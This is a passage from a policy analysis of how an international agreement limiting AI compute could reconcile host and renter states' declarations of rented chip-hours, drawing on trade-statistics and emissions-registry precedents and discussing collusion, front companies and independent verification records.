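| Disputed hours count against both | 531 | 352 | 888 |
| Host keeps the hours until it proves the rental | 531, or 519 with proof | 340, or 352 with proof | 876 |

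Using the higher figure would stop R from gaining anything by leaving out a rental that H had declared. But it would let H reduce its own total and increase R's by exaggerating how much it had rented to R. If H claimed another 50 million chip-hours, R could object, but the higher figure would still stand.

Using the host's figure has the same weakness and gives the same result in this case. The two rules differ only when the renter declares more than the host. A renter state under a cap has little reason to claim compute it didn't have, so its higher figure would probably be right, but the host rule would discard it. The host rule is attractive mainly because it is simple and providers tend to have better records, and it might be good enough among allies.

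Counting the disputed hours against both states deliberately counts them twice, so neither government gains by leaving the case open. That should speed up replies. H would also gain nothing from inventing a rental, because it could not subtract the hours. But a hostile host could still push a rival over its cap without harming itself, and a state that had answered every letter would be penalized because its partner had not replied. The rule might be tolerable for the few weeks of an investigation, but it would be a poor way to settle the final figure.

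The last rule places the burden of proof on whichever state would benefit. The chips are in H, so their hours stay in H's total until H shows that a company belonging to R had them, by producing the contract, evidence of who owns the customer, and the provider's allocation records. The hours would then move to R's total unless R could rebut the evidence, for example with a dated cancellation notice. The 12 million hours would always be in exactly one total, so the sum would remain 876 million.

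The two governments could settle contract 4 by finding out what provider B did with the chips, without deciding whose statistics are generally better. If B kept the chips reserved for the company all year and never issued a credit note, the hours belong to R, because the agreement counts reserved hours. If B accepted a cancellation before the rental began, H keeps them.

This rule seems the best of the six, although somebody has to judge the evidence. The secretariat could make a provisional decision, with an appeal to a small panel that neither H nor R controlled. Refusing to provide records would also need a consequence. Otherwise R could wait until H had made its case and then say that the customer's files were confidential. An adverse default would solve this by making R accept the hours if it didn't answer H's evidence by the deadline.

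If an agreement instead rewarded states for having more compute, for instance by giving them more votes, R should have to prove the rental. R would want to claim it, and H would have little reason to declare it.

### Using one government's record for both

The United States and Canada mostly avoid disputes of this kind by sharing their records. Since January 1990, each has used the other's import data to compile its figures for exports to that country, because customs officers had been recording imports more completely than exports, particularly at the land border. As a result, American companies don't have to file export declarations for most goods they send to Canada.

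For compute, the host would usually have the stronger record of quantity. H would therefore take Canada's role as importer, and R would copy H's figure into its own total. This would take little effort and remove the discrepancy at once, but it would not make the figure more accurate. If a Canadian customs officer enters the wrong product code, the mistake goes into both countries' statistics, and comparing them won't reveal it.

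The exchange works because the two governments use similar definitions and have little to gain by deceiving each other about the total. But American exporters must still file if the goods need an export licence or are only passing through Canada to another country. The US government has therefore kept its own record of sensitive goods and of trade through a third country, and large AI rentals have a good deal in common with both. Two rivals would have more reason than the United States and Canada to keep separate records, because without its own record R would be letting H decide whether R had complied.

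### Logs for emissions units

Climate negotiators created a stricter kind of shared record for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrial countries' greenhouse-gas emissions. Governments could buy and sell units, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. From 2007 the UN climate secretariat operated an International Transaction Log, which checked each international transfer before it took effect.

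The seller's national registry proposed a transfer and listed the units' serial numbers. The log checked, among other things, that the seller held those units and that nobody had already used or cancelled them. It then passed the proposal to the buyer's registry. The two registries updated their accounts only if the transfer passed the checks and the buyer's registry accepted it. The log also periodically compared its own records with each registry's holdings.

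A seller therefore couldn't record a sale of 100 units that the buyer recorded as 80. A similar log for compute would require a provider to register the number of chips, the dates and the customer before the rental began. The customer would confirm the entry, and software would reject it if the provider had already rented those chips to someone else. Contract 4 might never have become a dispute, because the company would have had to register the cancellation too.

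A log can only be used to verify what it records. In January 2011, thieves gained access to accounts in several European registries and moved about two million EU emissions allowances, which led the European Commission to suspend transfers. The allowances had genuine serial numbers, and the instructions came from real accounts. Checking who holds which units doesn't show whether the person ordering a transfer is entitled to do so. Similarly, an entry in a compute log could pass every consistency check but name the wrong customer.

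The Paris Agreement, which replaced Kyoto's approach, has a looser system that more closely resembles paired compute declarations. Under Article 6, a country that sells an emissions reduction must add the tonnes back to its own emissions balance, and the buyer subtracts them from its own. These entries, called corresponding adjustments, have the same structure as renter attribution. In both systems, the world total can end up too low if one state subtracts an amount and the other fails to add it.

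Governments report the transfers to the UN climate secretariat in a common electronic format. Staff check that each report is consistent with itself and with the reports of the other countries involved, and notify those countries of any inconsistency. Technical experts also review the reports. Under Kyoto, the log could stop a bad transfer, whereas the Article 6 check happens afterwards and depends on governments correcting their own reports. Governments have made few such transfers so far, so there is little evidence yet of how well the check works.

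| System | Number of records | When someone compares them | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Two | After the year ends | OPCW staff write to both governments |
| US–Canada exchange | One | Not needed for most goods | Both countries share any error |
| Kyoto log | Linked registries and a central log | Before a transfer takes effect | The transfer fails |
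| Article 6 | Separate reports from each country | After governments report | Staff notify the governments |

### When a single ledger would be enough

A ledger could replace paired declarations if nobody could rent chips without an entry in it. Emissions units came close to meeting this condition because they existed only in the registries, so a government that bought units outside the system would have received nothing it could use. But chips work just as well when a rental isn't recorded, so Provider B could give a customer access to 5,000 chips without entering the rental in the ledger.

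The agreement would therefore need another way to connect the entries to the hardware. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and require the provider to account for every chip. Registered rentals, the provider's own use and idle time would then have to add up to the hours the chips could supply. This would make it harder to leave a rental out, but a provider could still list rented chips as idle. Controls built into the chips could in principle prevent them from running for an unregistered customer, but that would be a much larger undertaking than collecting declarations.

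Both governments would also have to trust whoever ran the ledger. In 2022, OPCW members consulted on a technical answer to that problem, a prototype for recording chemical transfers with distributed ledger technology. Several parties hold copies of the same database, so no single party can alter an entry without the others noticing. The governments would still depend on companies to enter the right facts.

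A single ledger would remove the chance that two offices, working from different evidence, will notice each other's mistakes. Suppose provider A enters 210 million chip-hours instead of 200 million, and the customer's accounts department clicks "confirm" without checking its engineers' logs. The ledger now holds a wrong figure that both companies have approved. Under paired declarations, R might have collected the figure of 200 million from the engineers, and the difference would have prompted a letter.

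A ledger could keep that check by collecting two figures instead of a confirmation. The provider would register the contract at the start, so that both sides had the same contract number and customer name. At the end of each month, the provider would enter the chip-hours from its meters, and the customer would separately enter the chip-hours from its scheduling logs. Neither could see the other's figure until both had filed. Each government could inspect its own companies' evidence, and the ledger would take over the matching.

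This design would save the most work where discrepancies come from missing contract numbers, late invoices or different names for the same provider. It would help less with disputes about who ultimately owns the customer, because both companies would rely on the same entry. The renter state should therefore still check the owner against its own company register, even if it no longer compiles a separate declaration of the hours.

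## Whether discrepancies reveal concealed rentals

In the worked example, R says its company cancelled contract 4, the disputed rental of 12 million chip-hours. That may be true, but the discrepancy would look the same if R had left out a real rental to stay under its limit. The strongest claim made for mirror data is that it exposes this kind of concealment. Economists have tested this claim on trade in goods since the early 2000s, with results ranging from a convincing success to an accusation of smuggling that turned out to be largely unsupported.

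### Imports missing from China's records

Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, looked for goods that left Hong Kong for China in 1998 but didn't appear in China's import records. They compared the two governments' figures for 1,663 narrowly defined products:

> evasion gap = log(Hong Kong's recorded exports) − log(China's recorded imports)

A positive gap means China recorded less than Hong Kong did. Importers in China owed a tariff and value-added tax, which together averaged 36% but varied widely between products. If importers were hiding goods to save tax, the gap should be larger for products with higher taxes. Fisman and Wei found this pattern, with the gap about 3% wider for each extra percentage point of tax.

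The average gap was negative, so an investigator who checked only the average would have found nothing missing. It was probably negative because Chinese customs officers counted some goods from Taiwan and elsewhere as Hong Kong's after they had passed through its port. The same tax applied wherever the goods came from, so this mistake should have affected high-tax and low-tax products alike. It could lower the average gap but couldn't easily make the gap rise with the tax.

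Some of the evasion seems to have been mislabelling. The gap was wider for products with lower-taxed close relatives, which suggests that importers declared goods as similar products with lower taxes. For example, in 1996 the gap for the highest-taxed furniture in each narrow category was 64% larger than for the lowest-taxed. The Chinese government made furniture taxes uniform in 1997, and the difference fell to about 3%. The estimates also imply that raising the tax would not have affected the gap if all imports of a product were exempt from tariffs.

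The link between tax rates and gaps is strong evidence that evasion was happening, but it doesn't identify individual smugglers, because the gap for any one product could still be an ordinary recording error. Even after Fisman and Wei averaged the gaps for all products with the same tax rate, the tax explained only about a quarter of the variation.

### Goods that vanished on the way through Russia

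The European Union and the United Kingdom restricted many exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan then rose sharply. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, and European goods often reach them through Russian territory.

*Lost in transit* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compared what European countries recorded sending with what the three countries recorded receiving. The two figures were close from 2017 to 2021. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. More than $2 billion of goods a year were recorded as leaving Europe but not as arriving.

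Several details suggest that sanctions, rather than bad statistics, explain the fall in the ratio. The fall was about 30% greater for sanctioned industrial goods than for unsanctioned goods, and 18% greater for sanctioned dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The effect was about a tenth as large for neutral countries that border the customs union but don't belong to it, plausibly because goods bound for those countries leave a record when they cross the union's outer border. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the gap for those goods widened more slowly than the gap for other goods, or narrowed.

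Some unsanctioned goods also went missing, which weakens the case a little. But many Western companies had voluntarily stopped selling to Russia, so Russian buyers had a reason to get those goods indirectly too.

The comparison also missed about half of the abnormal rise in exports to the three countries, because customs officers there recorded those goods as imports. The three countries' own exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to their other exports. If a trader in Kazakhstan imports a German machine, declares it and then sells it to a Russian factory, the German and Kazakh records agree. A compute reseller could likewise declare the compute it rents, so that its records match the host's, and then rent it to someone else.

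A large proportional gap can also be a small part of the total. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025), in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, estimate that re-exports and missing goods together offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact overall, but more than half for many products.

### South Africa's gold

In July 2016 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published a study of commodity exports from five developing countries. The study compared each country's export records with its trading partners' import records and treated any gap beyond a 10% allowance for freight and insurance as deliberate misinvoicing. For South African gold, the gap was $78.2 billion between 2000 and 2014, which the study called a case of pure smuggling.

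South Africa's Chamber of Mines, which represented the companies under suspicion, hired the consultancy Eunomix to check the UNCTAD study. *A review of the UNCTAD report on trade misinvoicing* (2017) added other South African sources and put the discrepancy at $9.8 billion. The Chamber had an interest in that result, but the explanation is easy to verify. Until 2010 South Africa recorded most of its gold exports as monetary gold, which the UN database leaves out, while many buyers recorded the same bars as ordinary goods. South Africa later reported the exports without naming the destination, and the UNCTAD study ignored those entries.

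Östensson (2018), in *Misinvoicing in mineral trade*, accepts this explanation and adds that buyers probably counted gold from other African countries as South African if it had been refined in South Africa. Östensson concludes that the published estimates of misinvoicing are far too high and that nobody knows how common it is, but doesn't conclude that it is rare.

UNCTAD lowered its gold estimate to $57.1 billion in December 2016, mainly by leaving out the years after 2010, but it kept most of its other conclusions. One of its officials argued that the discrepancies were too large to come from human error or differences in method. Forstater (2017), in *Gaps in Trade Data ≠ Criminal Money Laundering*, calls this argument circular because the gold case had just shown that differences in classification can produce enormous gaps.

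Forstater's best example is platinum and silver. Most of the estimated $24 billion of misinvoicing came from a few years, including 2000 and 2002. The UN database has no South African platinum exports for those two years, whereas South Africa's own statistics show normal amounts. If the estimate were right, the industry would have switched from obeying the law to massive smuggling and back from one year to the next.

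A compute secretariat could repeat the study's mistake with Zambian copper. Zambia recorded large exports to Switzerland because Swiss companies trade the metal without bringing it into Switzerland. The study's first version found $17.3 billion of over-invoicing, while the second removed Switzerland and found $14.5 billion of under-invoicing. In the worked example, removing the row for rentals from H to T would likewise change the net discrepancy from +35 million to −25 million chip-hours, and R would appear to be declaring too much.

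Researchers still use mirror gaps to estimate illicit trade. Global Financial Integrity's *Trade Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Europe 2013–2022* (2026) takes the absolute gap between the trade figures reported by each pair of countries. The Washington think tank defends its estimates as orders of magnitude rather than exact figures. The same method gives 145 million chip-hours in the worked example, although only 12 million remained in dispute after the investigation.

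In *Trillion Dollar Estimate*, Nitsch criticises such figures for arbitrary assumptions, mixed methods and skewed samples. UNCTAD has itself become more careful. It now notes that metals often sit in bonded warehouses, and in later work it declined to infer illicit flows where recorded exports exceed imports.

### When a gap becomes evidence

The studies of Hong Kong and Russia are more convincing than the study of gold because they tested whether the gap grew where people had more to gain from hiding something, rather than relying on its size. Classification errors, late paperwork and other innocent causes can produce very large discrepancies, but there is little reason to expect those discrepancies to be larger for highly taxed or sanctioned goods.

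A compute secretariat could run the same kind of test. Renter states near their limit have more reason to hide rentals than those with plenty of room, and nobody has that reason before the limits take effect. The figures here are invented:

| Average discrepancy, as a share of the host's figure | Before the limits | After the limits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter states near their limit | 3% | 11% | +8 points |
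| Renter states with plenty of room | 3% | 5% | +2 points |

Two points of the increase appear in every state's records, perhaps because of a new form. The other 6 points appear only among states with a motive to conceal rentals, and would amount to about 22 million chip-hours on a flow of 360 million. The test needs figures from before the limits took effect, which is another reason to hold a trial exchange.

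Detecting mislabelled rentals would require a different comparison. If the agreement counted bare chips but not managed services, a renter near its limit might start declaring bare-chip rentals as managed services. The secretariat could check whether declared managed services grow in the same months as bare-chip rentals shrink. It could also look for an unusual number of rentals just below the reporting threshold.

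These tests would be weaker than the trade studies. Fisman and Wei had data on 1,663 products, but the agreement might include only 15 states, and a single careless survey could produce the whole pattern. Comparing individual providers and chip models would give more observations, though errors by the same government aren't independent.

The invented figures also have an innocent explanation. States near their limits probably have the fastest-growing AI industries, and late invoices cause larger errors when growth is fast. The secretariat would need to compare these states with others that are growing equally fast but are well below their limits. Even a positive result would only justify examining a group of states more closely, and wouldn't prove that R had hidden contract 4.

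### What each government gains from a false declaration

Hong Kong's officials had no obvious stake in the Chinese tax, so Fisman and Wei could reasonably treat Hong Kong's figures as correct. Host and renter states might both have a stake in the figures they declare, depending on how the agreement counts compute. No published study seems to have analysed these incentives, so the discussion below is inferred from the accounting rules.

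| Counting rule | What the host gains from | What the renter gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Renter attribution with a limit | Overstating rentals | Understating rentals |
| Host attribution with a limit | Hiding chips | Very little |
| Renter attribution with a reward for having more compute | Understating rentals | Overstating rentals |
| No limit or reward | Protecting its providers' secrets | Protecting its customers' secrets |

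When compute is attributed to the renter and subject to a limit, the two governments benefit from opposite errors. Each therefore has a reason to correct the other's figure, which is much of what makes comparing the figures useful.

Opposing interests also make a discrepancy harder to interpret. When Chinese imports fell short of Hong Kong's exports, the importers were the natural suspects. But if H declares more than R, either government could be lying, and the secretariat needs the contract to tell which.

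If the agreement instead counted all chips where they stand, declaring a rental would change nobody's total. R would have no reason to lie about its rentals, but it would also have little reason to survey its companies carefully. Its declaration could still expose hidden chips if its companies reported renting from a data centre that H had never declared, and R would have no obvious motive to invent such an entry. But R might prefer to keep quiet, since its companies would lose the computing if H had to switch the chips off.

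Providers and customers have interests too. Both usually want the rental to continue, and in 2026 both gained new reasons to be vague about who the customer is. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes instructions to sell at least 51% of services to non-Chinese companies. A provider over the limit would benefit if some of its Chinese customers appeared to be from elsewhere. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that serving Chinese clients could also expose providers to lawsuits under the new US rule on remote access.

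H's interest in an accurate figure helps only if its officials check what providers tell them instead of copying it. H will be most willing to check its own companies if their mistakes push H over its limit.

### When collusion is cheap

H and R could avoid a discrepancy by agreeing to omit the same rental. The rented chips' hours would stay in H's total, as if companies in H had used them.

Suppose contract 4 was a real rental. R's limit is 345 million chip-hours, and H's could be either 520 million or 600 million.

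| Declarations | H's total | R's total | R's limit of 345 | If H's limit is 520 | If H's limit is 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both declare contract 4 | 519 | 352 | Exceeded by 7 | Met | Met |
| Both omit contract 4 | 531 | 340 | Met | Exceeded by 11 | Met |

With the lower limit, H would have to break its own limit or switch off chips to help R, so it would probably refuse or demand a lot for its help. With the higher limit, H could help R without doing either. R could offer money, cheap loans or diplomatic support in return.

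The unused part of H's limit also caps how much H and R can hide. With a limit of 600 million chip-hours, H starts with 81 million to spare, so R could conceal that many before H exceeded its limit. That is enough for a training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 12 times the EU's threshold. Negotiators might be tempted to give generous limits to countries that host many chips but have few AI developers of their own, and those countries would then be the easiest partners for collusion.

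The totals for H and R, together with the reseller's 5 million unsold hours, still add up correctly, so an agreement meant only to limit the world's compute would still work, but one meant to limit R would have failed. Negotiators could let states openly sell each other the unused part of their limits. States would then have no reason to do this in secret, but R could legally have more compute than its original limit allowed.

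The calculation assumes that H has declared all its chips. If H has hidden 5,000, no total includes their hours. H can rent them to R without using any of its room, and both governments have a reason not to report the rentals.

### Matching declarations that are both wrong

Two governments can also file matching but false declarations without colluding. This happens in ordinary trade when the exporter and the importer show the same false invoice to both customs offices. Östensson quotes Global Financial Integrity's admission that mirror data can't capture this kind of fraud. A false customer name on a compute contract would work the same way, since officials in both countries would copy it in good faith.

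| Situation | What governments declare | Whose total is too high | Who has a reason to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front company hides the real customer | The host and the front company's state agree | The front company's state | That state, if it is near its limit |
| A reseller is in a state outside the agreement | Only the host files | Nobody's | Nobody |
| A data centre is undeclared | Nothing | Nobody's | Nobody |
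| A foreign customer passes as a domestic one | Nothing | The host's | The host, if it is near its limit |

Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can hide who owns a customer, and that a customer can disguise its total compute by spreading its training over several data centres. In November 2026 a CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). An official who checked only where such a company was registered would attribute it to the United States instead of China.

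The parent rule should catch a simple case like this, because the front company's own state can look up who owns it. If that state doesn't look, it has to count the chip-hours as its own, so a tight limit would encourage its officials to be thorough. A state well below its limit might not check.

States outside the agreement are a more serious problem, because they have no limit. Suppose H declares 50 million chip-hours as rented to a company in state N, which hasn't joined. H subtracts them and N files nothing, so the chip-hours count toward no state's total. If the company in N is reselling to R, H and R both benefit and no declaration contradicts theirs.

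The simplest remedy is to keep these hours in H's total, like disputed hours, unless another member of the agreement accepts them. H would then have a strong reason to find out whether R was the real customer, because proving it would lower H's total by 50 million. The rule is hard on hosts with genuine customers in small countries that haven't joined. A modest allowance for such customers would help, as long as hosts had to document who they were.

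If N is the host instead, only R declares the rental, and R has a reason not to. The US rule on remote access applies to chips in countries that have not joined any agreement, so US licence files might be the only other record to check against R's declarations.

A data centre creates no discrepancy if neither government declares it. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight H100s, a common arrangement, they could supply about 64 million chip-hours a year, roughly nine times the fixed tolerance of 7 million. At an undeclared site, none of this would appear as a discrepancy.

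In domestic disguise, the chips are known but the user is misidentified. Someone abroad might work through a locally registered company or hide a computer's location, which Tan notes is possible with ordinary privacy software. The host then counts the hours as its own. As with collusion, this disadvantages the host only if it is close to its limit.

### Records that neither government wrote

The secretariat needs evidence from other sources to test declarations that match. Each of the main possible sources can reveal some kinds of concealment but is nearly useless against others.

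Chipmakers know how many advanced chips they have sold. If their sales to buyers in H exceed the number of chips H has declared, some chips are missing from the declaration, unless the buyers exported them. A registry would track each chip by its serial number after the sale.

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips. A secret data centre may be hard to detect, and developers may learn to spread training across many small sites. Chips already in use would still have to enter the registry through declarations and physical counts.

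A chip could also confirm its location by responding to servers around the world, which would use the delay to estimate its distance. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could make it appear to be somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart expect that better security is needed to prevent this.

In November 2026 the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require something of this kind. Companies could comply through inspections, signed statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could implement the measures, though they put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements untested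 and potentially infeasible.

A March version of the Chip Security Act would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, quotes that deadline in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and considers it far too long. Even a perfect registry would show only where the chips were, not who was renting them.

Electricity meter readings can test a provider's claim that its chips were idle, because chips in use draw much more power than idle ones. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the 1,370 chips in contract 4 would draw about one megawatt, not counting cooling. That would be noticeable at a site with 5,000 chips but easy to overlook in a national total for 100,000.

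Ordinary meters can measure electricity use, but reliably estimating computing from their readings is still difficult. Baker and colleagues describe power sensors that could be added to existing data centres and list several unsolved engineering problems, including how to model the power that a given job should need. Power data also wouldn't settle the dispute over contract 4, because the agreement counts reserved hours even if the chips are idle.

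Bank records can point to rentals that R's survey missed, and they may also show who is behind a front company. If a firm with three employees rents $200 million of computing, whoever supplied the money is probably the real customer.

No published work seems to have tested such records against compute declarations. The records would work poorly for large corporate groups, which can settle debts internally without a visible transfer to the provider.

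Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could be used immediately if governments grant access. Besides counting chips, inspectors could compare a provider's allocation records with the contracts, if the agreement let them see both. Rehman objects that the US bill calls only for "periodic" audits, and argues that visits should be random or at very short notice so that nobody has time to move evidence.

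The people who run the chips often know who the customer is, so whistleblowers and interviews are among the few checks that could expose a well-constructed front company. Baker and colleagues rate both as relatively simple and supported by precedent, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

| Record | Best at catching | Usually misses | State of development in 2026 |
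|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Undeclared chips | Chips resold abroad, the customer's identity | Companies have the data, but no treaty body collects it |
| Chip location checks | Chips moved to another country | The customer's identity | Congress is debating a requirement, and security is unproven |
| Electricity use | Chips falsely listed as idle | Small rentals, the customer's identity | Meters exist, but the analysis needs research |
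| Payments | Rentals missing from the renter's survey, some front companies | Payments within a corporate group | Statisticians use them for trade, but not for compute |
| Inspection | Wrong chip counts, false allocation records | Undeclared sites, skilful front companies | Usable now if governments allow it |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Front companies, hidden sites, collusion | Secrets known to a few loyal people | Usable now, with uncertain results |

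Criminal investigators can combine several of these records, and they have powers that a treaty secretariat would probably lack. In July 2026, Singapore charged four companies over alleged false representation involving servers that went on to Malaysia, and authorities seized $56 million in assets (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Neither case has established guilt. Both concern chips rather than rentals, but investigators looking into a suspicious rental would want much the same documents.

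### Checking declarations that already agree

A secretariat that investigated only discrepancies would never discover collusion or a convincing front company. It would also have to audit some of the contracts whose declarations match, since there would be too many to audit them all.

Suppose 100 contracts match, but three of them name the wrong customer. If the secretariat audits ten at random, and an audit always uncovers the truth, it has a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three. If 20 of the contracts look suspicious, including all three false ones, ten random audits among those 20 would have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

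The incentive analysis suggests that such a group should include contracts involving hosts well below their limits, renters close to theirs, resellers outside the agreement, or new companies that rent far more computing than their staff could plausibly use. Some audits should remain random, because companies would soon learn what the secretariat considered suspicious and arrange their contracts to avoid it.
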